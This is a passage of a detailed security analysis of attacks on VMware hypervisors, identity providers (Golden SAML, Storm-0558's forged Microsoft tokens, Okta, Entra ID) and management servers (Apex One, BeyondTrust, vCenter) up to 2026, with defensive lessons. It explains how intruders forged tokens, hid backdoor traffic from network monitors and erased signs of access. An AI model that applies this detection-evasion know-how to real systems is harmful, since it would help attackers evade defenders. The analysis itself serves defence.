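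The toolkit's backdoor communicated through the same blind spot. Any guest on the compromised host could send it commands through VSOCK, a service that carries data over VMCI. These messages pass directly from the guest's VMCI driver to the hypervisor, bypassing the guest's network software, so an agent that inspects network traffic misses them. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems elsewhere on the network also miss them, because no packet leaves the host.

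An agent has a better chance of catching the attack before the escape. The toolkit had to turn off VMware's drivers in the guest and load a vulnerable one, and Huntress published detection rules for both actions. After the escape, defenders have to look on the host. An administrator can list the host processes that have a VMCI connection open, but the list shows little more than process numbers, so identifying the malicious one means examining its memory. The toolkit turned VMware's drivers back on and restored a configuration file it had changed on the host. A reboot removes the backdoor and the intruder's access, but also some of the evidence.

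Kaspersky's *ESXi ransomware* (2026) describes the hypervisor layer as still difficult to monitor. Even the host's own logs may be incomplete. *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited CVE-2026-41709, a flaw that lets an ESXi administrator perform operations without leaving a log entry. As with UnDefend, the low severity rating does not reflect how much the flaw can help an attack that uses other means.

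### What the sandbox around VMX achieved

Because of the sandbox, the attackers had to find an additional flaw, CVE-2025-22225. Broadcom's advisory lists it for ESXi but not for Workstation, where taking over the VMX process can be enough to run code on the host. Broadcom drew the same distinction for a later VMCI flaw, which it described as "contained within the VMX sandbox" on ESXi.

Containment is more useful here than in Defender, where a compromised scanner may stop protecting the computer even if it stays in its sandbox. Each VMX process serves only one virtual machine, which the attacker already controls, so the other guests are unaffected as long as the sandbox holds.

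The sandbox did not hold against a developer with enough time and money. The extra flaw needed to escape it added time and expense only once, while somebody was building the toolkit. After that, an intruder could run all the steps with one program, so the sandbox made the attack no harder to carry out.

The sandbox also doesn't cover every virtual device. The table compares five flaws, all of which require high privilege in a guest.

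| Virtual device | Flaw | Where the attacker's code runs on ESXi |
|---|---|---|
| VMCI | CVE-2025-22224 | VMX process, inside the sandbox |
| VMCI | CVE-2025-41237 | VMX process, inside the sandbox |
| USB controller | CVE-2026-123912 | VMX process, inside the sandbox |
| VMXNET3 network adapter | CVE-2025-41236 | Host |
| VMXNET3 network adapter | Out-of-bounds write, published July 2026 | Hypervisor |

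CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-026* (2025) gives the results for the two flaws whose identifiers begin with CVE-2025-41. Researchers had demonstrated both in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working exploits. Paganini's *Broadcom patches critical VMware flaws exploited at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reported that the company STARLabs SG earned $150,000 for the network adapter flaw. The second adapter flaw also came from Pwn2Own. It lets an attacker run code "in the context of the hypervisor", according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026).

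The reason is probably speed. VMX handles devices that are not critical to performance, but a server's network adapter is critical, so ESXi presumably processes at least some of its traffic in the kernel. Symantec and CrowdStrike also had kernel code that interpreted complicated data, and there too a single mistake was enough to cause a failure because no second barrier contained it.

The USB flaw in the table was one of 23 that Broadcom disclosed on 24 November 2026. PCQuest's *VMware’s 23 security flaws reveal the cost of centralised infrastructure* (2026) reports that the sandbox contains the flaw on ESXi, but the flaw can compromise the underlying computer on Workstation and Fusion, VMware's hypervisor for Macs. Two more serious flaws in the batch, both with a severity of 9.8, were in an ESXi service that handles input and output filters. According to Mynavi News, an attacker who can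 reach that service over the network may be able to run code on the host without first controlling a guest. Broadcom's advisory listed no attacks that used any of the 23 flaws.

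## Identity providers: Microsoft's signing key, Entra ID and Okta

An attacker with the right token can log in to other people's services without breaking into any of them, whereas an attacker who takes over an antivirus engine or a hypervisor has to make a program misbehave on a particular machine. The token login also looks ordinary in the services' logs.

Besides stealing the signing key to forge tokens, an attacker can copy a token the provider has already issued to a user and act as that user until the token expires. This works because many services use bearer tokens, which they accept from anyone who presents them.

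### Golden SAML and the SolarWinds intrusions

Many companies run an identity provider on their own premises and have cloud services accept the SAML tokens it signs, so that staff need only one login. *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017) gave its name to an attack in which someone steals the provider's signing key and uses it to forge these tokens. The attacker can log in as any user, with any privileges, and some applications accept even users who don't exist. No vendor can patch this, because the services are working as designed.

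Intruders used the technique in 2020, after hiding malicious code in Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. Microsoft's *Customer guidance on recent nation state cyber attacks* (2020) explains that the code gave them a foothold in a customer's network, from which they gained administrative rights. They could then take the SAML signing certificate and its private key, and impersonate anyone in the organization.

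A second login factor did not stop them, because a forger never contacts the provider that checks it. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector* reported that CISA, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all warned that attackers were bypassing multifactor authentication this way.

The intruders already controlled much of the victim's own network by the time they could steal the key. The key extended their access to the victim's cloud services. According to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, they used their privileges there to set up further access that was difficult to detect. A stolen key keeps working until someone replaces it, even if the victim has cleaned every infected machine and reset every password.

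Microsoft (2020) wrote that the attackers it observed in its cloud during the campaign had either forged tokens or used stolen administrator credentials, such as passwords. It did not say how common each method was.

Other vendors' products share the weakness. Redmond Magazine (2021) quotes Microsoft's Weinert warning that the attack affects any vendor's identity system and any resource that relies on SAML logins. Forged tokens came up again in 2026 with vCenter, the server companies use to manage VMware's hypervisors.

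Weinert advised looking for unusually long expiry times to find forged tokens. Microsoft detected odd tokens signed with customers' own certificates, and warned those customers that attackers had probably broken into their internal networks as well. But a forger who copies the expiry times and other details of a customer's real tokens leaves much less to find.

### A consumer key that worked for business accounts

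Each signing key in the SolarWinds intrusions belonged to one organization, but in 2023 a group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 (Antique Typhoon since August 2024) used Microsoft's own key for signing consumer account tokens. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel with members from government and industry, and it described the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

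Microsoft created the key in 2016. Identity providers are supposed to replace, or "rotate", their signing keys regularly so that a stolen one stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but for consumer accounts, whose identity system was more than 20 years old, it still rotated keys infrequently and by hand. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. That year it linked a major cloud outage to the manual process and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams when an active key was too old.

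The key should still have worked only for consumer mailboxes, such as Hotmail accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for business ones. Some customers wanted applications that would accept both kinds of account, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both in one place. From then on, a service had to check both that a token's signature matched one of the published keys and that this key was allowed to sign for that kind of account.

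Microsoft gave developers a software library that checked whether a token's signature was valid. Microsoft left them to check whether the signing key was meant for that type of account, and said so in the documentation. When the developers of its mail system switched to a shared list of consumer and business keys in 2022, they wrongly assumed that the library did both checks and did not add the second. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations, therefore accepted a token for a government official's mailbox even though it was signed with a key meant for consumer accounts such as Hotmail.

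As with CrowdStrike's missing twenty-first value, two components were built on different assumptions and nobody tested them together. The default was also unsafe. If Microsoft's own mail developers misunderstood the library, outside developers could easily have done the same. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the stolen key could have worked for other applications, including third-party ones, that did not validate tokens properly.

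Together, the key and the missing check gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Storm-0558 read the mail of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks the attackers limited the number of targets to avoid detection, so the number of organizations breached reflects the attackers' choices more than the access the key gave them.

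### How the State Department noticed

The State Department found the intrusion with a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time an application opens mail in a mailbox. At the time, customers could see this log only if they paid Microsoft for a premium service, which the department had done. It had also written its own detection rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", which compared the applications opening its mailboxes with the usual pattern. The rule produced several alerts on 16 June 2023. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

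Microsoft at first assumed that attackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices, which are more common ways into a mailbox. It discovered only on 26 June that the tokens had not come from its own identity system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, acting on Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices in case the attackers had stolen tokens from them, but nothing was wrong with the devices.

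Other victims had much less information. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that attackers had taken data from it two days earlier, but later logs showed that they had had access since 6 June. Microsoft could turn on the better logging for the department from then on, but it couldn't supply the earlier records because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. The campaign's start date is also uncertain, because Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The first known access was on 15 May.

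CISA simulated the attack with its own tokens and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Most victims had no way to see these entries. Free access to the log would have helped only some of them. The Board heard that few organizations analysed this large log in any detail, while the State Department had been doing so for about three years.

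The victims also could not shut the attackers out themselves. Microsoft emailed Congressman Don Bacon, advising him to change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent and changed his password without using its link, but a new password does not stop someone who can forge a login without one. Only Microsoft could end the attackers' access. It revoked the key in late June and then saw them turn to phishing, which suggests that the revocation worked.

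### Microsoft's revised account of the theft

Microsoft tested 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including that an insider stole it when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of the failed program's memory. Microsoft wrote that a race condition had left the key in this copy, and that staff then moved it to a debugging system on the ordinary corporate network. Storm-0558 had compromised the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

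On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It now said the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft kept its more general hypothesis that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the attackers had reached it through the engineer's account. It had no logs of the theft because it no longer kept records from that period.

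Some circumstantial evidence supports this hypothesis. Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. The engineer had joined when Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020. Microsoft believes that the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave that device access to its own network. But Microsoft has produced no direct evidence that connects this intrusion to the key.

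The Board objected most strongly to the delay. Microsoft realized soon after publication that its September account was wrong and told the Board so in November, but it corrected the account only four months later, after repeated questions. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material", but they surely were material to customers. The September post listed several faults and marked each as corrected, so a reader would have concluded that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw that exposed the key. Unless someone knows how the key was taken, no one can rule out another being taken the same way.

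### The Board's findings

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The first conclusion is well supported. However the attackers obtained the 2016 key, it would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys by hand, automated the process, or set an alert for old keys. If Microsoft had properly checked which accounts a key could sign for, the attackers could not have used this one against the State Department or any other business customer. Microsoft supplied most of the facts behind these findings.

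The Board also found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt much of its identity system after a Chinese espionage campaign in 2009, which the Board says the security industry also attributes to Storm-0558. This comparison is a little weaker because the Board learned about the other providers' systems largely from those providers, which compete with Microsoft. Still, it seems fair to expect Microsoft to have prepared for the theft of signing keys, since a well-known group had been attempting such thefts for over a decade.

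A poor security culture is harder to demonstrate than a missing check. As evidence, the Board pointed to the decision to stop rotating keys, the slow correction, and a separate intrusion disclosed in January 2024, in which a different state's hackers read senior Microsoft staff's email. It recommended that Microsoft consider putting off new features until it had substantially improved security. Joyce (2024), who had served on the Board, took a more favourable view of what followed, writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security.

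### Okta's support system

Okta provides logins for other companies. In autumn 2023, an intruder broke into the system where its staff handled customers' support requests. Customers had uploaded working login tokens to that system, which let the intruder into some of their accounts without stealing a signing key or entering the service that issues tokens. Bradbury (2023), in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, stressed that the support system was separate from the production service. That separation held, but the uploaded tokens meant it gave less protection than one might expect.

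The session tokens were in HAR files, which record what a browser exchanges with a website. Support staff use these files to find out why a page isn't working. If the customer was logged in during the recording, the file can include the session token, which the website accepts as proof that the browser has already logged in. Someone who copies the token can continue the session without a password or a second factor. Okta advised customers to remove tokens before uploading a file, according to Channel Futures' *Okta Confirms Breach of Support Case Management System*. Removing them automatically on upload would have been more reliable.

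*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) traced the break-in to a service account, meant for software instead of a person, that could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's username and password to that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely obtained them by compromising the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

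Three customers reported suspicious activity before Okta found the cause:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | The intruder gains access to the support system |
| 29 September | 1Password, which makes a password manager, reports suspicious activity |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust, a security company, reports suspicious activity |
| 12 October | A third customer does the same |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust gives Okta an internet address that the intruder had used |
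| 16 October | Okta searches for the address and finds the service account |
| 17 October | Okta disables the account and revokes the session tokens in the files it knows about |
| 19 October | Okta finds further downloads, revokes the tokens in those files, and alerts all customers |

Okta began investigating on the first day but suspected that malware or phishing had compromised 1Password. That was a natural assumption when only one of its thousands of customers had reported a problem. It became much less plausible on 2 October, when a second customer reported something similar.

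Okta was also looking at the wrong log entries. The system recorded one kind of event when someone opened a file from within a support case and another, with a different identifier, when someone went directly to the list of files, as the intruder did. Okta searched for access to cases and then for the files attached to them, so it missed the downloads for 14 days. Unlike most of Storm-0558's victims, Okta had the evidence in its logs, but it needed a customer's help to find it.

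In early November, Okta put the number of affected customers at 134, which was under 1% of its 18,400 customers, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Data Breach* (2023). The intruder had used the stolen tokens to take over sessions at five of them, including 1Password, BeyondTrust and the internet company Cloudflare. BeyondTrust said its own products had immediately stopped the attack on its Okta administrator account, and that neither its systems nor its customers were harmed. BeyondTrust had a commercial interest in crediting its products, but it correctly identified where the attack had come from.

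Okta later found that far more customers were affected. On 28 September, the first day of the intrusion, the intruder had run a report on the support system's users. When Okta's investigators recreated the report, their file was smaller than the one recorded in the log. They eventually realized that the intruder had removed the report's filters and so downloaded the names and email addresses of every user of the system. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) states that this affected all customers of its two main services, except those in certain US government environments and users of a separate support system.

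These losses were much less serious than the loss of the session tokens. For 99.6% of the people on the list, the only contact details were a name and an email address. But many of them administered Okta for their employers, so an attacker with the list would know whom to deceive. In addition, 6% of Okta's customers did not require administrators to use a second factor. Okta later announced that an outside forensics company, Stroz Friedberg, had found no evidence of further malicious activity.

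Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes cases from the second half of 2025 in which criminals, still seeking HAR files, paid contractors for ones containing live session data from the contractors' clients. In another campaign, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, an application that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, to copy customer data in bulk. Identity problems gave attackers their first access in 83% of the incidents that Google's investigators handled in large cloud and online software services. That figure includes deceived help desks and stolen passwords as well as tokens. The identity provider itself presumably worked correctly in most of these cases.

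### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations, serves all of them from one system and gives each its own "tenant", a separate set of users, settings and permissions. In July 2025, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a vulnerability that let him act as an administrator in any tenant, except possibly those in separate national clouds. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) called it the most impactful Entra ID vulnerability he would probably ever find.

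The flaw involved undocumented "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's services use among themselves. When Exchange makes a request to another service on a user's behalf, it can present a token, signed by Entra ID, that entitles it to act for users. It puts this token inside a second one that names the user. The second token is unsigned, so Exchange can name any user for the 24 hours that the first token lasts.

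This already required a great deal of trust within one tenant. The second mistake was in the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing Entra ID. It accepted an Actor token issued for one tenant together with an unsigned token that named a user in another. Mollema noticed this when he changed the tenant in a test token. He expected a refusal, but the only error he got was that the user didn't exist. He confirmed the flaw in other test tenants he had legitimate access to.

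The missing check was similar to the one whose absence had helped Storm-0558. In both cases the signature was genuine, but the service did not check whether it was valid for the account in question. Separating consumer from business accounts, or one company's tenant from another's, therefore depended on each piece of software making that check. The older the interface, the less likely it is that anyone has recently verified that it does.

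Mollema thought the Actor tokens should never have existed. They bypassed the access rules that organizations set for their users, nobody could revoke them, and Entra ID kept no log of issuing them. Practical 365's *Death by Token* adds that in 2018 Microsoft had officially retired the service that issued them. If that is right, an attacker could have taken over current systems through a service that was supposed to have been gone for seven years.

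Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on 17 July. In August, Microsoft also blocked the use of customers' own credentials to obtain Actor tokens for the old interface. The speed of the fix shows an advantage of a central service, since Entra ID's customers had nothing to install. By contrast, thousands of ESXi hosts were still unpatched ten months after Broadcom released its fix.

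In a short notice on 4 September, Microsoft said that customers did not need to act. SecurityWeek thought such a notice could create a false sense of security because it gave little idea of how far an attacker could have gone. The Stack (2025) reported a severity score of 9 out of 10, while Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability* lists both 9.0 and 10.0 from different sources.

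No one is known to have exploited the flaw, and Mollema reports that Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers can check this only in part. Changes to a tenant usually left an audit log entry that combined an administrator's account name with the display name "Office 365 Exchange Online", and Mollema published a search for such entries. But reading data through the old interface left no trace that a customer could see, so an attacker could have copied a list of users, or the recovery keys for encrypted laptops, without alerting the victim.

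### Key custody, rotation, token binding and logs

The Board recommended that cloud providers keep signing keys in isolated systems, using hardware security modules where feasible. Such a module signs what other systems send to it without releasing the key, so the key never enters an ordinary server's memory and can't appear in that server's crash dumps. The Board accepted that traditional modules may not scale to the largest services, and thought it most important to isolate the key and release as little of it as possible.

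A hardware module would have helped the SolarWinds victims less. An intruder with full control of the identity provider can't copy the key out of the module, but could presumably still use the module to sign forged tokens. The company could at least log those signing requests, and the forgeries would stop once it removed the intruder from its network.

Automatic rotation limits how long a stolen key works. The Board gave monthly rotation as an example. If Storm-0558 took the key during its intrusion of April to August 2021, at least 20 months passed before the first known use, and monthly rotation would have invalidated the key long before then. Rotation does much less against an intruder who still has access and can steal the next key too. It also has its own risks, as the 2021 outage showed, because a service that hasn't received the new public key will reject valid logins. That risk is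 a reason to automate and rehearse rotation, but Microsoft stopped rotating keys instead.

Providers can also limit what each key covers. If every customer has a separate key, a thief who steals one key can use it to get into only one organization. The Board reported that Oracle's cloud already required a separate key pair for each customer.

Another option is for the provider to record every token it issues and have its services look each one up. A forged token would have a valid signature but no record, so this would have stopped Storm-0558 from the outset. Google told the Board that it did this wherever possible. The drawback is that services must then check the provider's records before accepting any token. The Board noted that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins.

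Token binding is meant to stop attackers from using copied tokens. One emerging standard, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret key on the user's device. The device signs every request with this key, so a token copied from a HAR file is useless without that key. Binding does not stop an attacker who has the provider's signing key, because they can forge a token bound to their own device. In the Storm-0558 case, binding would mainly have helped the investigators, who could have ruled out stolen tokens sooner.

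Okta introduced a weaker form of binding for its customers' administrators. If an administrator's session reappears on a different operator's network, Okta requires a new login. This is easier to deploy because it requires nothing from the user's device. However, an attacker who can get an address on the same operator's network will pass the check. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in. At first, customers had to turn the feature on. Okta also began ending administrators' sessions after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity, unless the customer chose otherwise. With these limits, many of the tokens in uploaded HAR files would have expired before an intruder could use them.

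The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' data, including their own, keep the logs for at least six months, and let customers see them at no extra charge. By the time of its report, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for the detailed logs. The Board also wanted providers to log all access to systems that hold signing keys and keep those records for at least two years after a key expires. Such records might have shown how Storm-0558 got the key. When Mollema published his findings in September 2025, logging for the Azure AD Graph API was still in a very limited preview, and he knew of no tenant that had it.

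## Management servers in 2026: Trend Micro Apex One, BeyondTrust and VMware vCenter

A company with 10,000 endpoint agents manages them from a management server, a central computer that sends settings, updates and commands to all the others. Hypervisors and remote support tools have management servers too. An attacker who controls one can command all the machines its administrators can.

In the worked example with invented figures, the company lost 10,000 machines because a malicious file reached every one of them and exploited a flaw in the agent. An attacker can get the same result by breaking into one machine, the management server. This works even if the agents have no flaws, because they are designed to carry out the server's instructions.

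The SolarWinds intrusions of 2020 began with Orion, a management product. In 2021, a ransomware group took over servers running Kaseya's remote management software and used them to send ransomware to the computers those servers managed. In 2026, attackers exploited flaws in management products from Trend Micro, BeyondTrust and VMware.

### What a console can command

A management server needs standing authority over the machines it manages. *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's incident response company Mandiant, describes that authority for vCenter Server, which manages VMware's ESXi hosts. vCenter creates a high-privilege account called vpxuser on every host, and an attacker who controls vCenter inherits that account's authority on all of them. The attacker can also reset the root password of any host. This gives the attacker the same control over a host's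 virtual machines as escaping from a virtual machine would, but on all the hosts.

Many companies divide their systems into tiers, so that someone who manages laptops can't change the domain controllers. Carrera points out that control of vCenter makes these tiers irrelevant, because domain controllers often run as virtual machines.

Management servers are harder to strip of privilege than scanners. Symantec could have unpacked files in an ordinary process, because unpacking needs no special rights, but a console that couldn't reconfigure machines would be of little use. Companies can more easily limit who can reach the console.

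### Apex One and the score of 6.7

Apex One is Trend Micro's endpoint security product. Its agents report to a central server, where administrators set policies and investigate incidents. In May 2026 Trend Micro disclosed CVE-2026-34926, a flaw that let an attacker modify "a key table on the server" to deploy malicious code to the agents, according to Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)*.

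Programmers call this kind of flaw a directory traversal. A program that takes a file name from someone else is supposed to stay within one folder. If it doesn't check the name properly, a name that includes steps up to the parent folder can lead it to files elsewhere on the disk.

To exploit the Apex One flaw, an attacker needed access to the server and administrator credentials obtained in some other way. The attack worked only on servers that customers ran themselves, and Trend Micro had patched the servers behind its cloud versions in April. The company had seen at least one attempt to exploit the flaw but gave no details, so it isn't clear whether any malicious code reached an agent. SecurityWeek's *TrendAI Patches Apex One Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* called the vulnerability "another" exploited flaw in the product. NVD's *CVE-2026-34926* (2026) shows that CISA added it to the KEV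 catalogue on 21 May, the day Trend Micro published the record. CISA gave US federal agencies until 4 June to install the patches.

The Apex One flaw scored 6.7 out of 10 for severity, or "medium". The four Defender flaws that could give an attacker SYSTEM privileges each scored 7.8, although each attack gave control of only one computer. With the Apex One flaw, an attacker could put code on every computer that gets updates from the server. A company that patched strictly in order of score would have fixed Defender first.

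Part of the difference is justified. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) lowers a score when an attack is hard to start, as it is when the attacker first needs administrator credentials. An attacker who already has those credentials could presumably weaken the agents' policies without exploiting any flaw.

The ratings for the flaw's effects on integrity (unauthorized changes) and availability are harder to defend. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34926* (2026) reproduces the ratings behind the score, which put both at "low". That seems wrong for a flaw that lets someone install malicious code on other machines. With both rated "high", the standard formula gives 7.5.

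Even a score of 7.5 would not reflect the number of agents. CVSS records whether a flaw's effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the Apex One score includes this, but not how far they spread. The score is therefore the same for 10 agents as for 10,000. CVSS also scores each flaw separately, while an intruder combines several steps. Someone who steals an administrator's password and then exploits this flaw could take over all of the company's agents, but CVSS does not score the theft, and the flaw looks moderate.

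### Armory Castle enters through BeyondTrust

Armory Castle is Google's name for a suspected Chinese espionage group that it previously tracked as UNC5221. Google and Mandiant described the group's break-ins on 15 October in *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). On 19 November, they described its later attack on vSphere, VMware's name for vCenter and ESXi together, in *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). Cybersecurity360 (2026) rightly cautions that the link to China is an intelligence assessment, not public proof that a government was responsible.

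BeyondTrust, whose warnings had helped Okta find its intruder in 2023, makes Remote Support, which IT staff use to connect to distant computers and repair them. It runs on an appliance, a system the vendor supplies already set up for one job. In late August 2026, Armory Castle was exploiting CVE-2026-102764, a flaw that let an attacker upload arbitrary files to the appliance. BeyondTrust released a patch about six weeks later, on 8 October.

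According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw* (2026), the group worked its way up from the web service's account to root, which gave it access to every credential the appliance stored or passed on. It changed a compromised account's rights from "No Access" to "Administrator", so it could start remote sessions on the systems the appliance managed. It also used the product's file transfer feature to copy software inventories and other internal documents from a user's desktop. The group needed no further flaw for much of this, because BeyondTrust had built these functions for support staff.

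### From vCenter to a domain controller's data

The group next moved to Linux appliances inside the victim's network. Markovic (2026) reported in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* that these appliances had no endpoint detection and response tools. According to Carrera, vCenter and ESXi don't support standard agents either. The company could have had a good agent on every laptop and still received no alert from the machines the group was moving through.

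From one of these appliances, the group attacked vCenter with a tool that Google calls BONESAW. The tool exploited CVE-2026-123890, a flaw in the directory service that holds vCenter's accounts. The service uses a login protocol called Secure Remote Password, in which a user proves they know a password without sending it, and both sides end up with the same secret session key. IT-Administrator's *Admin ohne Passwort* explains that the software generated certain timestamps predictably, which let an attacker work out the session key without knowing a password. That key gave the attacker a session as vCenter's built-in administrator.

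vCenter also signs its own login tokens, so it is an identity provider for the systems it manages. BONESAW created a new administrator account and copied the directory database, which contained the signing key. With a second tool, SAWSNAKE, the group could then forge tokens for any user, as in the Golden SAML attacks of 2020.

The group turned on remote command-line access to vCenter, stole the server's master key and a database password, and immediately turned the access off again, so an administrator who checked the setting later would have seen nothing unusual. It then logged in to ESXi hosts as vpxuser and root, and copied the Active Directory database, which holds the password data for a Windows domain, from a Windows server's virtual disk. It moved the files to the BeyondTrust appliance, and Google thinks the group probably sent them out from there.

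The attackers behind the 2025 ESXi exploits apparently needed three flaws to escape a virtual machine. Armory Castle did not need to escape one, because vCenter has access to the hosts as part of its normal function.

To keep its access, the group installed BEARBONES, a modified remote-login program, and LAZYBONES, which receives commands through the messaging service Slack. Slack traffic is common in many offices but much less common from a Linux appliance, and Network Security Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit Critical VMware vCenter Zero-Day to Gain Admin Access* (2026) lists such traffic among the signs of this intrusion.

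### How long the head start was

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Build date recorded in BONESAW |
| 29 July | Broadcom fixes two other vCenter flaws, CVE-2026-59309 and CVE-2026-59310 |
| Late August | Armory Castle exploits the BeyondTrust flaw |
| Early September | The group runs BONESAW against a vCenter server already patched for CVE-2026-59309 |
| 8 October | BeyondTrust releases its patch |
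| 19 November | Broadcom fixes CVE-2026-123890, and Google and Mandiant publish their report |
| 20 November | CISA adds CVE-2026-123890 to the KEV catalogue |
| 24 November | Broadcom fixes a third flaw that bypasses vCenter's login |

Logs recorded the use of BONESAW in early September, more than two months before the patch. If the build date is accurate, the group had a working tool more than four months before the patch. Mandiant acknowledges that anyone can alter such a date, so it alone does not prove when the group built the tool.

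iTnews' *VMware fixes third vCenter auth bypass days after patching exploited flaw* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Mandiant has evidence the group knew of CVE-2026-123890 before 29 July. On that date Broadcom fixed CVE-2026-59309, which exposed the same kind of session key by a different route. If so, the group did not find CVE-2026-123890 by studying that fix and looking for similar mistakes nearby, and it already had another way in when Broadcom released the fix.

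A head start this long is not unusual. Marvi, Chew and Boonyakarn (2024) reported in *Chinese Espionage Group UNC3886 Found Exploiting CVE-2023-34048 Since Late 2021* that another group had used a VMware flaw for about two years before VMware patched it in October 2023. That group also favoured systems that can't run endpoint agents, which may help explain why nobody noticed for so long.

Broadcom's advisory for CVE-2026-123890 did not mention the attacks, according to Markovic. An administrator who read only the advisory would have known to install the patch but not to look for an intruder. CISA was much clearer about the urgency. It gave federal agencies a three-day deadline of 23 November, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Critical VMware, Cisco, and Apache Flaws as Espionage Attacks Emerge* (2026).

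The third login bypass, CVE-2026-123903, was in the same directory service, and administrators who had just updated vCenter 9.0 or 9.1 had to update again. For vCenter 8.0, the advisories listed the same fixed version for both flaws. Four parties had reported the third flaw, which suggests that many people were now examining this component. Broadcom did not say whether anyone had exploited the third flaw.

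Nobody has published how many organizations Armory Castle attacked through vCenter. Mandiant's chief technology officer said only that investigators had looked into "multiple incidents". More attackers may start to exploit the flaw. Clubic's *VMware : une faille critique exploitée depuis septembre* relays a report that someone on an underground forum was offering an exploit for $30,000. A seller's claim is weak evidence that the exploit works, but once Broadcom has released a patch, other attackers can study it to find the flaw.

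### Why a patch does not remove the intruder

The November patch stops an attacker from using the flaw to log in, but it does not cancel anything the attacker took or created before the company installed the patch.

The stolen signing key is the clearest example because, as in the SolarWinds intrusions, it keeps working until the company replaces it and its certificate. If the group copied the key in September and the company patched vCenter in November without replacing the key, the group could still log in as any administrator in December.

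Replacing the key isn't enough. Cybersecurity360 advises companies to also deal with open sessions, unauthorized administrator accounts and any other secrets the intruder may have taken. The stolen Active Directory database is a separate problem, because changes to vCenter don't change Windows passwords. The company also has to clean the BeyondTrust appliance, where the group changed files so that its access would survive a reboot or configuration reset.

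The order of this work also matters, because an intruder who still has a backdoor on vCenter can copy the new signing key. It seems safest to preserve the evidence first, then install the patch and remove the backdoors and extra accounts, and finally change the keys and passwords.

Deciding whether to replace the key is harder for a company that finds no signs of an intrusion. Cybersecurity360 notes that the absence of known indicators doesn't rule out an attack, and an intruder who controls the server can delete its records. If many machines could reach vCenter between September and November, replacing the key is probably worthwhile anyway. Replacement takes some planning, but a company that keeps the old key would have to prove that nobody copied it.

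### A flaw in the log collector

In July, Broadcom fixed CVE-2026-59310, a directory traversal flaw in vCenter's Syslog server, which collects logs. The Apex One flaw was also a directory traversal, but this one scored 9.8 because an attacker could exploit it over the network without logging in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker could use it to run code on the management server.

The German security firm Quirso discovered attacks on the flaw while responding to an incident. It first saw compromised systems contacting the attacker's servers on 3 August, five days after the advisory. Another 151 victim addresses appeared the next day, and by 5 August Quirso had seen about 95% of the eventual 361. The addresses were in 47 countries, with just over half in Germany, the United States, Turkey, Iran and France. The number of victims may be smaller than 361, because one organization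 can have several addresses, or larger, because Quirso could count only the systems it knew about.

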